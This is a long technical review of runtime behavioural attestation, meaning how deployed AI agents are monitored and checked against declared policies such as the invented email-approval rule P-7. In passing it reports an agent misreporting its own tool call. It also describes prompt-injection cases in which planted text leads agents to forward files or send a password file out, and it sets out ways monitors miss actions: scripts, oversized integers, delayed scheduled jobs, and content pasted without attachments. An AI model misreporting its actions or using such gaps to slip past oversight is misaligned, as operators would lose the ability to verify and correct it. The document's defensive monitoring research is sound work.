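# Runtime behavioural attestation of AI agents: checking deployed agents against their declared policies

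## What behavioural attestation is and who takes part

Runtime behavioural attestation is a method for checking whether a deployed AI agent has kept to the rules its operator declared. A monitor records what the agent does, the operator or an outside party compares the record with the rules, and the result is issued as a signed statement that people outside the operator's organisation can check. The method takes its name and much of its vocabulary from remote attestation, a computer security technique in which one machine shows another what software it is running. Its use on AI agents is new. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still listed runtime behavioural attestation as an open gap in April 2026, and most of the systems built for it so far are prototypes.

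The glossary entry *attestation*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a narrow technical sense and a broader one. In the narrow sense, a machine signs a set of measurements held in its hardware, and whoever requested them validates the signature and the measurements. In the broader sense, which comes from the standard ISO/IEC 17000, attestation is a statement that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. Behavioural attestation needs both senses because it uses signatures to back a statement about requirements.

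### A document agent and its policy

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses the invented example of a firm whose document agent may read one folder of files, summarise them and email documents. The firm publicly states that "a person approves every external email". Policy P-7, version 3, turns this statement into a checkable rule. Each email with an attachment that the agent sends outside the firm must fall within a grant, a permission that the firm's authorization server issues for a named recipient and attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent, though one approval may cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. P-7 covers less than the public statement because it excludes emails without attachments.

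Suppose a client wants to know whether the firm complied with P-7 in March. The client could ask the firm, which has an interest in the answer. It could ask for the agent's log, but the agent's own software wrote that log. It could also inspect the agent's code and settings and still not learn which emails the agent sent outside the firm.

An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act through tools such as file access or email. The part of that software that runs the model is the harness. The model only produces output, so to send an email it produces a request that names the email tool and supplies arguments (a recipient, an attachment). The harness carries out the request and passes the result back. That exchange is a tool call. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents, treats a run as a finite sequence of such calls. A trace is the ordered record of the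 events in a run. The declared policy is the operator's versioned statement of what the agent may, must and must not do. If the firm tightens P-7 in April, emails sent in March are still checked against the version in force when they were sent.

Two pieces of cryptography link the records. The first is a hash, a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash, so the hash can identify the file. Under P-7, the grant identifies the attachment by its hash, and the firm's mail gateway, the server that every external email must pass through, computes the hash of each attachment it delivers. If the two hashes match, the delivered attachment is the one the grant covers.

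A signer computes a digital signature from a record and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly that record. However, *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that a valid signature does not show that the record includes every relevant fact or that what it includes is true.

### The roles in remote attestation

The usual names for the participants come from *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an architecture for remote attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. The document is informational, so nobody is required to follow it, but Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck (2026) describe it as a foundational framework in *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, a review of 110 publications from 2020 to 2025. In one of the cases that motivate *RFC 9334*,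 a bank's system might refuse to transact with another system unless it knows the other is in a good state.

The architecture concerns devices, and the document agent fits it with some adjustment.

| Role or item | Meaning in RFC 9334 | The document agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The firm's deployment: agent, harness, authorization server and mail gateway |
| Evidence | Claims that the verifier appraises | The agent's log, the log of grants and the gateway's delivery log |
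| Reference values | Values that the verifier compares with those claims | The recipient and attachment hash in each approved grant |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | An auditor whom the client trusts |
| Attestation result | The verifier's output about the attester | A signed finding on whether the March emails met P-7, version 3 |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make its own decision | The client, deciding whether to send the firm more confidential files |

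Reference values carry over least well from device attestation to agents. A device's manufacturer typically supplies them in advance, often as a list of hashes of approved software. Nobody can list approved emails in advance, so each human approval creates the reference value against which the verifier later compares one email or one batch. The log of grants is therefore both evidence and the standard for checking other evidence, and anyone who could add a grant unnoticed could make a violation appear compliant.

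Birkholz and colleagues also separate two sets of rules. The verifier applies one set to the evidence, and the relying party applies its own to the verifier's result. P-7 belongs to the verifier's set, but the client decides whether P-7 is strict enough. A client who wants a person to look at every email individually might receive a sound positive result and still take its files elsewhere. This division explains why the RFC distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a quality of the attester, from trust, which is another party's choice about the attester.

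The RFC further divides the attester into a target environment, which is examined, and an attesting environment, which collects claims about the target. For agents, this may be the most important division. The attesting environment must collect claims in a way that prevents the target from falsifying them. In the firm's case, the agent and its harness are the target, and the mail gateway is a reasonable attesting environment because it handles each email whatever the agent's log contains. The harness's own log would not be enough by itself, because the harness is part of the target.

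The role names alone do not prevent this. The RFC allows one entity to hold several roles at once, so the firm could run the agent, appraise the logs and sign the result, and every role in the table would still be filled. A relying party expresses its trust in a verifier by storing that verifier's public key, or the key of an authority that vouches for it. A client that stored the firm's own key for this purpose would again be relying on the firm's own claims.

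### From attesting code to attesting conduct

Remote attestation began as a way to check which software a distant machine had loaded, which is a narrower question than whether a system behaves well. *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) describes how to do this on an ordinary computer. When the machine powers on, it first runs a small piece of code that nobody can alter. This code hashes the next piece of start-up software and protects the result with a separate security chip. The next piece then does the same for its successor, and so on until the operating system is running. The procedure leaves a record that a remote party can use to judge the loaded software, but it does not stop bad software from loading.

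Sailer and colleagues, then at IBM, extended the chain to applications by having the Linux kernel hash each program before it ran. The resulting lists were short enough to check, with no more than 500 entries on one author's workstation and about 250 on a typical web server. But a web server's behaviour also depends on the requests it receives and the contents of its database. Sailer and colleagues found that hashing those inputs is useless, because the remote party cannot predict which values would be acceptable. The same limit always applies to an agent that reads a folder of correspondence.

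The same year, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) objected to the whole approach in *Semantic Remote Attestation*. They argued that the remote party wants some assurance about a program's behaviour but receives only the identity of an executable file. Inferring the behaviour from the identity requires trusting the vendor. The method also handles software updates poorly, since users can apply patches in too many combinations for any list of approved versions to cover. They proposed running the program inside a trusted virtual machine, a layer of software that executes the program and can therefore observe it, and having that layer attest to the program's properties.

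Haldar and colleagues built two prototypes. In one, modelled on the Gnutella file-sharing protocol, the remote party sent over a small program that checked every outgoing message. It tested whether the network address a machine announced was its own, and whether a file it offered existed. Passing 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checks. The other prototype tested the speed and arithmetic accuracy of volunteers' computers in a distributed search for large prime numbers. The checks were simple, and without trusted hardware, the chain of certificates started at the operating system. Still, a rule that the remote party cares about and a monitor that applies it from outside the program are the main parts of behavioural attestation, and the design has both.

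Gu, Ding and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Driven Remote Attestation*, likewise proposed to verify a remote system's compliance with expected and enforced behaviour. Kil's dissertation of the same year, *Mechanisms for Protecting Software Integrity in Networked Systems*, dealt with a program's memory. Hashing fails there because the correct contents keep changing as the program runs, but some relations hold throughout. For instance, when a function finishes, it must return to the instruction just after the one that called it, and an attacker who diverts the program by overwriting the return address breaks that relation. Kil's system, ReDAS, checked such relations continuously and sealed a record of any violation into the security chip, so that an attacker who later took over the machine could not erase it unnoticed. *Remote attestation to dynamic system properties* (2009) presented the system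 to a wider audience. In Kil's tests on real applications, ReDAS raised no false alarms and slowed the applications by 8 per cent on average. It needed the applications' source code, and Kil left open how to find all the properties worth checking.

Much later research takes the same approach. In control-flow attestation, the verifier reconstructs or validates the path a program took through its instructions. Wegscheider and colleagues describe this as a common way to provide runtime evidence.

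All of these memory and control-flow checks look for a program that has departed from its design, but an agent can go wrong while all its software works as intended. For example, a document in the firm's folder might contain an instruction to forward the whole folder to an outside address. In this attack, known as prompt injection, the model reads the instruction along with everything else and may act on it. If it does, the harness makes a well-formed call to a tool that the agent is allowed to use, and only the recipient and the attachment are wrong. The hashes from start-up still match, the memory is intact, and the harness follows the same path as for a legitimate email.

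Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, use the term "hijacked authorized agent" for a hijacked agent that holds valid credentials and stays within its permissions, and so passes all identity and access checks. Their own system, AEGIS, monitors agents on scientific computing clusters. They place it in the same line of work as Haldar and Kil, but it attests whether the agent's observed actions satisfy constraints drawn from its task. Checking actions is still necessary with newer hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that an agent running proprietary code can use trusted hardware to prove that specific code ran, but that this alone will not convince a verifier that the code has any particular trust property.

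A hash either matches or does not, but conduct has to be measured against a rule that somebody wrote. Li and colleagues concede that their guarantee is only as strong as that rule. For example, an agent that pasted the folder's contents into the body of an email, with no attachment, would not violate P-7.

### Access control, evaluation and logging

Attestation provides evidence of what an agent did, whereas access control determines what it may do. In Zhao's case, the agent's configuration lets it send email to any domain and includes an approval step. This establishes what the agent could do in March but not what it did, because a configuration contains no record of transmissions. Attestation and access control can use the same mechanism. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) proposes an architecture in which each external call produces a signed receipt and the system rejects any call without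 one. Even if this block works perfectly, an outsider still needs evidence of whether it was switched on.

Pre-deployment evaluation shows what an agent did in tests. If the document agent sought approval correctly in a hundred trial folders, the client has some reason to expect it to behave well in March, but can't tell from the trials which emails went out. Test results are also a poor guide to how an agent will perform in other settings. Zhao reports on a set of rules for spotting agent configurations with excessive permissions, scored from 0 to 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The overall score was 0.654, but it ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on where the configurations came from, and these scores don't show how well the rules would work in a new deployment. Evaluation has one advantage over attestation, which is that testers can stage situations that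 never came up in March.

Ordinary logging is the practice most similar to attestation, and the line between them is less sharp because attestation relies on logs. The problem is who writes those logs. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares an agent's signed action record to a logbook that an aircraft's crew keep for themselves. The record may be honest and careful, but "the witness is also the suspect". A flight recorder is more trustworthy because someone other than the operator builds it, seals it and controls when investigators open it. Legal duties to keep logs do not solve this problem on their own. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events but, as Zhao observes, does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

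### From policy to reliance

For the March emails, the process starts when the firm declares version 3 of P-7 in terms precise enough to test. The harness, the authorization server and the mail gateway each produce evidence of what happened. A monitor compares that evidence with the policy and reaches a verdict, and the firm signs a compliance claim that names the emails, the month and the policy version. The client's auditor then appraises the claim by checking the signature and judging whether the underlying records are strong enough to support it. The client then decides whether to rely on the result.

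Each step depends on the output of the one before it, and later steps can do little to correct earlier errors. If an email left through a route that the gateway does not cover and the agent's log omits it, the monitor can still apply P-7 correctly to every recorded email, the firm can sign in good faith, and the signature will verify.

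## Stating a policy that a monitor can check

A policy is precise enough to test if two people who apply it to the same trace must reach the same verdict. The document firm's public statement, "a person approves every external email", does not meet that standard. Readers could disagree about whether a single approval can cover a batch of documents, and about whether an email to a contractor with an address at the firm is external. P-7 settles the first question. To settle the second, the firm also has to list the email domains that count as its own.

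### Forms of declaration

Staff and customers can read a policy in prose, but software can apply it only through something that interprets language, usually a second language model. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably such a model applies explicit rules. The test used Auto Mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code in which a model reviews commands before they run, and gave the model the full text of a formal policy with the lists of permitted hosts. Auto Mode stopped 307 of 344 attacks. Some of the others got through because the model treated unlisted hosts inconsistently. Its verdict on the same run could also change between attempts, so an auditor who repeated the firm's check might get a different answer.

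Other parties can learn what an agent is for from its capability description. In Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for delegating work between agents, this description is an agent card. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference page for the protocol, defines the card as a "self-describing manifest" that covers the agent's identity, its skills, how to communicate with it and what security it requires. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) includes a card for a weather agent with one skill, looking up current conditions in cities. Another agent can use this card to decide where to send a question about London, but a monitor cannot tell from it which tools the weather agent may call, where it may send the data it reads, or whether it may answer a question about last winter's snow in Boston.

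These gaps follow from the purpose of the cards. The company Storyteq tells its developers not to look for tools or permissions in a card. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents cooperate without revealing their plans or how their tools work. According to Red Hat, developers designed such declarations for discovery and routing, not enforcement. Red Hat's own audit tool, AgentTrust, needs a language model to judge whether an agent has kept to its card.

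Allow-lists and budgets are much easier to check. An allow-list names the files, hosts and tools that the agent may use, and a budget caps an amount, such as the volume of data it may send out. Li and colleagues combine the two in AEGIS's constraint profiles. With an allow-list, the monitor checks each action against the list separately. If the list permits the mail tool and the client's domain, it permits every attachment to that client, whether or not anyone approved it. A budget keeps a running total across actions, but its author has to choose carefully what to count. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 under a $5,000 cap. A monitor that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished yet. Adding up requests instead would block the third.

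That case comes from the release of Dogwood, a formal policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Dogwood extends Cedar, an earlier AWS language that evaluates each request on its own, regardless of earlier events. This makes Cedar policies suitable for automated analysis, but a Cedar rule cannot by itself check for an earlier approval, as a Dogwood rule can. One example in AWS's documentation lets an agent sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and the same number of shares came back within the past hour, which is close in form to P-7. However, according to InfoQ, Cedar's automated analysis does not work on policies with such conditions. A formal rule can also fail to express what its author meant.

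### What a finite trace can settle

A monitor only ever has a finite trace, and some rules are impossible to decide from one. The standard definitions come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions. A property P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P goes wrong at some finite point:

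for every σ ∉ P there is a step i such that σ[1..i]β ∉ P for every continuation β

Here σ[1..i] means the first i steps of σ. Nothing that the system does after step i can repair the violation. "The agent never emails a blocked address" is a safety property. P is a liveness property if no finite execution rules it out:

for every finite α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P

"The agent eventually answers every deletion request" is a liveness property, since a client who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a firm might promise that a file will stay encrypted until a person releases it (safety), and that someone will release it (liveness). A monitor can detect that the file was decrypted before its release, but can never establish that nobody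 will release it.

Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching a system and halting it before a violation. One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor for this rule needs two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" at the first read, after which it permits no sends.

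Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. If the firm promises to answer deletion requests within 30 days, an unanswered request becomes a violation on day 31. Schneider pointed out that a monitor still cannot enforce a limit in units of real time, because halting the system does not stop the clock. For attestation, the monitor only has to record that the deadline passed.

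*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, uses three verdicts for a run that is still in progress. A rule is satisfied if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies it, violated if no continuation does, and inconclusive otherwise. Their example is a rule that some event must not happen before a program calls its initialisation function. The rule is violated if the event comes first and satisfied if the call does. Until one of them happens, either verdict would be misleading.

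P-7 applies to every email, and the next one might violate it, so a monitor can never return "satisfied" while the agent keeps running. The firm can still make a definite claim about March once the month is over. No more March emails can occur after that, so a monitor with the full trace for the month can return "satisfied".

### P-7 as a formula

Let approve(r, h) mean that a signed-in person approves a grant for recipient r and attachment hash h. Let revoke(r, h) mean that someone withdraws the grant, and send(r, h) that the agent emails an attachment with hash h to an outside recipient r. P-7 then becomes:

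for all r and h: always ( send(r, h) → ( ¬revoke(r, h) since approve(r, h) ) )

The inner bracket is true if somebody approved the pair earlier and nobody has revoked that approval since. An approval for a batch of ten documents counts as ten approve events. An email with two attachments to two recipients counts as four send events, each of which needs an approval. The formula lets the agent send the same document to the same client any number of times on one approval, which the prose version of the rule doesn't make clear. If the firm wants a fresh approval for each send, it needs a different formula.

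To apply this policy, the monitor needs to store only the pairs that have a live grant. It adds a pair at each approval, removes it at each revocation and looks it up at each send. The table shows four events for a document with hash a41.

| Event | Live grants afterwards | Verdict on P-7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. approve(client, a41) | (client, a41) | Not yet known |
| 2. send(client, a41) | (client, a41) | Not yet known |
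| 3. revoke(client, a41) | None | Not yet known |
| 4. send(client, a41) | None | Violated |

Events 2 and 4 are identical, so an allow-list would treat them alike. The violation is final because a new approval at event 5 would come too late for event 4. P-7 is therefore a safety property. Basin and colleagues (2012) classify history-based access rules in general the same way. If March had ended after event 3, the verdict for the month would have been "satisfied".

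The formula works only if its events are defined correctly. Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages works as intended only if "send" covers every way of sending one, some of which may be hard to find. The definition of an approval must similarly exclude a mere request for approval, so the AWS rule for share sales looks for a positive response. The monitor also needs the correct order of events. The authorization server records approvals and the mail gateway records deliveries, so if their clocks differ by two seconds, a compliant email can look like a violation. InfoQ notes that Dogwood also depends on trusted timestamps and authenticated events.

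Suppose the firm also promises that the agent's summaries disclose no identifying information. It could write this as "always ( send(m) → ¬identifying(m) )", which has the form of a safety property, but the monitor can't check it because "identifying" isn't defined in terms of anything the monitor records. Whether a text identifies someone depends on what its reader already knows, which isn't in the trace. For example, a summary that mentions the village's retired surgeon gives no name, but the neighbours will know who it is. A language model could classify each summary, but its classifications would be estimates with an error rate.

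The promise is also partly about the flow of information. Schneider explains that information flow depends on what would have happened in other possible runs, so it can't be determined from a single trace. In practice, operators can substitute a stricter rule that a monitor can check. The firm could forbid the agent to send any email once it has opened a personnel file, which would prevent many disclosures but also block much harmless work. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) suggests a finer distinction, under which an email may be safe if its body derives only from a public document and unsafe if it derives from both a sensitive file and an untrusted document. A monitor can apply such a rule only if it tracks where content came from.

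### Tether's labels and proofs

Tether, a system by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, does this for agents that work through a command line. Its policy language keeps a security state with three parts:

- a map that gives each file or network address a label, for example Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret in rising order, with a separate scale for whether the content is trusted
- the agent's context taint, which combines the labels of everything the agent has read so far
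- the agent's privilege level, either user or administrator

The language has eleven abstract actions, such as read, write, copy and upload, each with a fixed rule for how it changes the state. Reading a file raises the taint to at least that file's label. Writing to a file passes the taint on to the file. Copying a file gives the copy the original's label but doesn't change the taint, because the content never reaches the model.

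A rule can therefore depend on earlier actions without mentioning them. In the main example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a sensitive server inventory over it, and uploads the report again with the same command. A rule that permits uploads only of Public files allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy changed the report's label. The same rule works if the agent first moves the inventory through several temporary files. Dogwood stores past events but no labels, so a precise rule needs a separate pattern for each sequence of copying steps. With m kinds of copying action and chains of up to k steps, the rule needs m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. For three kinds and up to four steps, it needs 120 patterns and still misses any chain of five steps.

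Tether infers the abstract actions from what each command does. It runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, records its system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) and holds network requests until the policy allows them. If the command violates the policy, Tether discards the changes. System calls show that a script read one file and wrote another, but not whether any content passed between them, so Tether treats the second file as containing content from the first. This lets a monitor check a rule about information flow on a single trace, but it causes false alarms. For example, a search through every file on the machine also opens the secret ones, and Tether may then block the agent even if the agent used nothing from them.

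Sistla and colleagues built the language inside Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. They proved four general properties of the policy language: adding a permissive rule never overrides a refusal, nothing can bypass a policy that the author marks as required, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and a refused action leaves the security state unchanged. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they tested. One is that an agent that starts without Secret data never gets any into its context. These proofs hold for permitted sequences of abstract actions, however long the sequence, which testing could not establish.

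The proofs do not cover the translation from system calls to abstract actions. If Tether missed some way of copying a file, the copy would carry too low a label, and the inventory could leave the machine while every proof remained valid. To look for such gaps, Sistla and colleagues ran randomly generated file operations and compared Tether's decisions with the correct ones. They also had an agent attack Tether on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions as they fixed the flaws they found, including a failure to follow hard links (additional names for the same file). The proofs also assume the initial labels are correct, so if somebody labelled the inventory Public, the agent could upload it and every proof would still hold.

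On recorded runs, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 per cent. Auto Mode with the policy text wrongly stopped 3.5 per cent. Tether's scope includes only runs in which it could trace and model every action, which excludes background processes and database queries. It also excludes attacks that lie purely in content, such as malicious code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2 per cent of runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other need a language model to inspect the content.

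P-7 cannot be written in the published language, because none of the language's eleven actions is an approval. An approval would have to lower a document's label for one recipient. Sistla and colleagues left out the standard action for lowering labels because their policy did not need it, but they expect it to be easy to add.

### Where policies come from

AEGIS lets an operator write a policy by hand, start from a template, or have a language model derive one from the agent's task.

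People who write policies by hand tend to produce rules that differ slightly from what they meant, like the cap that counts completed transfers. Large policies also take a long time to get right. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took around five years of community effort. Their method helps by requiring, for each property the policy writer states, either a proof that the policy guarantees it or a sequence of actions that violates it, but it does not check properties the writer leaves out.

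A template saves work but may grant permissions that agents of that type usually need but the agent being deployed doesn't. For instance, a template for document agents might permit email to any domain even though the firm has only six clients.

When a language model writes the policy, the main danger is that it resolves an ambiguity without flagging it. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* presents a way to turn prose into Dogwood rules. If a model read "a person approves every external email" as one approval per session, the resulting rule could still be formally valid, and the monitor would enforce it. An attacker might also influence the policy if the task description included text from outside the firm, so the firm should lock the policy before the agent opens any untrusted document. Li and colleagues conclude that people still need to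 review inferred and template-based profiles when the stakes are high.

A language model proposed rules for Tether's test policy. The researchers ran them on traces from the benchmarks, rechecked the seven properties and revised the rules until they stopped blocking too much harmless work. Because the researchers tuned the policy on these traces, a new deployment may well have a false-alarm rate above 4.7 per cent.

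### Binding a policy to one run

A firm whose agent had violated version 3 of P-7 could claim that a laxer version was in force at the time, so the verifier needs a way to tell which version applied to the run.

The hash of the policy file identifies the version, but two files with the same rules will have different hashes if their spacing or order of entries differs. The firm can avoid this by converting the policy to a standard form before hashing it. The Agentic AI Foundation describes this procedure for agent cards, where the publisher formats the card according to RFC 8785, which fixes the spacing and the order of entries, and then signs the result. A policy file in the same format can go through the same steps.

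The hash also has to cover everything else that affects the verdict. In Tether's tests, all tasks shared the same rules but had different labels and permitted hosts, so anyone who could edit the labels could weaken the policy without changing a rule. For P-7, the hash has to cover the list of the firm's own domains, because if the firm added a contractor's domain, emails to the contractor would no longer need approval.

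Even a complete hash does not show that a particular run used the policy. AEGIS signs each profile and links it to the agent's job number from the cluster's scheduler, so that an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive profile. Li and colleagues do not specify how the link works. One option is a signed start record that contains the run's identifier, the policy's hash and the time. The monitor would reject any policy with a different hash and include the hash in every verdict. The firm would also have to give the start record to an outside party before the agent's first action. Otherwise, it could sign a record for each version of the policy and later present whichever suited it.

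If the firm tightens P-7 during a long run, the monitor has to record the change and the new hash in the trace, so that the verifier can check each email against the version that applied to it. The new version should also state whether an approval given before the change still covers an email that the agent sends after it.

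## Collecting evidence of what an agent does

A monitor can apply P-7 only to events that reach it, so its verdict depends on where the firm places the recorder. The main options are the harness, a gateway or proxy on the agent's calls to its tools or model, and the kernel (the core of the operating system, through which programs open files and use the network). If the document agent emailed a client a 300-kilobyte contract, the record of that email would look quite different at each point.

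### Hooks inside the harness

Many harnesses let the operator register a hook, which is code that the harness runs at a fixed moment, such as just before a tool call. In the contract example, the hook receives the name of the email tool, the recipient and the path of the attachment. It can also hash the attachment and look up the grant. P-7 is about recipients, attachments and grants, so the hook's record needs almost no interpretation.

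The record is much less informative when the agent works through code. If the agent writes and runs a script that connects to the mail server to send an email, the hook records the command to run the script but not the email. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect, including remote tool calls, shell commands and background processes. By the paper's analysis, a harness's own permission checks cover five of them.

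A hook can also fail on calls it should handle. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested Oathpost, a policy system of Shaw's own design, at four points of deployment. Its hook for coding agents could not process whole numbers of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more, so it never sent calls containing them to the service that makes and records decisions. Depending on the settings, Oathpost either refused such a call without a decision record or did not stop it and only added one to a count of evidence gaps. Since the agent chooses the arguments, a hijacked agent could have kept a call out of the decision log by including one such number. The suite's own test cases missed the fault, and Shaw found it only by generating 1,360 more.

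The operator controls the hook, but an agent that can run shell commands might edit the harness's settings or log. The design in *Agentic process evidence* therefore keeps the log store and the signing key out of reach of the agent's tools, though the paper does not report the design in operation. The recorder also has to copy the tool call itself, because the agent's account of it can be wrong. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when its tool call specified Ashburn. An operator can detect such errors by having a wrapper around the tool log each call to a directory that the agent's user account cannot write to.

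On one laptop, Shaw measured a median of 43.9 milliseconds per decision through the hook and 39.5 through a wrapper in the agent's own process. Both figures include the time taken to evaluate the policy and save the decision, so the hook itself adds little.

### Gateways and proxies

A tool gateway receives the email tool's name and arguments after the call leaves the harness, and it can also record the tool's response. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a checkpoint called Aegis (a different system from Li and colleagues' AEGIS) that records the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision for each call it intercepts. The firm can run the gateway on a separate machine, under an account the agent cannot access, so that a hijacked agent cannot alter the entries. The firm's own administrators can still alter them unless someone outside the firm runs the gateway.

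A gateway records only the traffic that the operator sends through it. In the analysis by Toyoda and colleagues, a gateway in front of remote tools covers one of the 15 paths, or three if the operator also routes local tools through it. If the agent's script emails the contract by connecting directly to a mail server, the gateway does not record it. Operators can close this gap by blocking direct connections, which stopped both of the direct network actions that Toyoda and colleagues tested. The firm's mail gateway closes the gap only for email, since no external email can leave by another route. In Zhao's case, the agent's log contained three of the four emails that the mail gateway recorded.

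An entry in a tool gateway's log shows a request or a decision, but doesn't prove that the action followed. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested Oathpost in 70 runs with crashes, frozen components, full disks and other faults. Oathpost saves each decision before it answers the agent's software, and across 155,946 requests, every decision it returned was in the log. But the log also held 287 decisions for requests that got no answer, and another 4,548 decisions reached the software after it had stopped waiting. An auditor who found an "allowed" entry for emailing a contract would still need evidence that the email was sent.

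At low load, the server spent about 45 per cent of its time per decision on saving the decision first. One customer's agents could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second, which is ample for a document agent but could limit a large fleet. In the earlier comparison of deployment points, Shaw measured a median of 91.8 milliseconds per decision at the tool gateway and 54.7 at a proxy for web traffic.

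The firm could also put a proxy between the harness and the model. The proxy requires no cooperation from the harness and records the prompts and the model's responses, including its request to email the contract. The harness might block or change that request, so the log doesn't prove that the contract was emailed. The log would also contain the text of any client file that the model read, so the firm would have to protect a second copy of that confidential text.

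### The operating-system kernel

Whichever program sends the contract must make system calls to the kernel to open the file and connect to the network. On Linux, a monitor can record these calls without changes to the agent or the harness by using eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), a facility for loading small programs into a running kernel and attaching them to chosen events. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the kernel analyses each program before loading it and rejects it if the analysis cannot establish, for example, that the program uses memory safely and does not run without limit. An accepted program runs every time its event occurs and passes a record to software outside the kernel for storage.

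A kernel recorder has to follow every process the agent starts, because watching only the harness's main process would miss the shell that ran the agent's script. In the system from *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), one eBPF program adds each new child process to the watched set as soon as its parent creates it.

Toyoda and colleagues calculate that a monitor in the kernel could cover 13 of the 15 paths. It cannot cover tools that act only within the harness's memory, and its coverage of jobs the agent hands to a system scheduler depends on which events it watches. Actual coverage can be much lower. When they ran 15 test actions against the kernel-level tool from *ActPlane* (2026), eight passed unchecked, including all seven tool calls. The test actions used only four of the paths, so the figures for the other 11 rest on analysis. If the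 email tool runs on a different machine, the kernel on the agent's machine records the connection to the tool but not the sending of the email.

Loading or removing an eBPF program normally takes administrator rights, so a hijacked agent without those rights cannot switch the recorder off, but the firm can. Recording caused modest slowdowns in published tests. Cui and colleagues measured 0.2 to 3.5 per cent on two machines that repeatedly created processes and handled files. *ActPlane*, which also enforces policies, reports 1.9 to 8.4 per cent.

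### From system events to their meaning

The kernel's record covers more of the agent's activity than a hook's, but it is harder to check against P-7. If the email tool runs on the agent's machine, sending the contract might produce these events:

| System call | What the record shows | What P-7 also requires |
|---|---|---|
| openat | A process asked to open the contract | Whether the contract became an attachment |
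| read | It read 300 kilobytes | Whether the contents match an approved hash |
| connect | It connected to the mail gateway | Who the recipient was |
| sendto | It sent about 400 kilobytes | Whether those bytes contained the contract |

The byte counts differ because email usually encodes attachments as text, which adds about a third to their size. Encryption then hides the content, so the recorder can't hash what left the machine. The agent could produce much the same events by reading the contract, writing a summary and emailing the summary with a large image. The record would therefore fit an approved disclosure, an unapproved one, or no disclosure of the contract. Sistla and colleagues had the same problem with Tether, which treats a similar sequence as a single upload.

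*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that control agents' actions, describes a basic limit of kernel monitors. They can enforce a fixed ban on an address or a file, but they lack the context to determine whether an action fits what the user wanted. The specification bars vendors from claiming compliance based on kernel monitoring alone.

Some recorders try to recover the context by linking kernel events to the model's messages. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to copy those messages at the software library that encrypts and decrypts them. It then links a model response to later system events using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event follows within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a filename, address or command from the response appears in the system call. In one test, a web page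 with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send a system password file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events from the attack into 37 and passed them to a second language model, which judged the agent's actions inconsistent with its task. On three programming tasks, each run three times, AgentSight slowed the agent by an average of 2.9 per cent.

These clues fail if the agent arranges for something to happen later. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a script and schedule it to run an hour later. The system's scheduler, which does not descend from the agent, then ran the script, which opened a connection for an attacker. AgentLoupe gives each interaction with the model an identifier and passes it to the files that the agent writes and to any process that later opens them. Bao and colleagues used these identifiers to trace the delayed connection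 back to the original request. AgentLoupe slowed three other tasks by 4.5 to 8 per cent. They tested only two such attacks and have not measured how often the links are wrong.

Cui and colleagues use similar markers for files and processes, but do not use the model's messages. In their test, a script from the agent wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated program later read it. Their system, Agent-Warden, linked the two in all 30 runs of each configuration. Langfuse, a tool that records events inside the agent application, did not record the later read. The markers do not survive a restart, and Agent-Warden misses programs that read a file by mapping it into memory.

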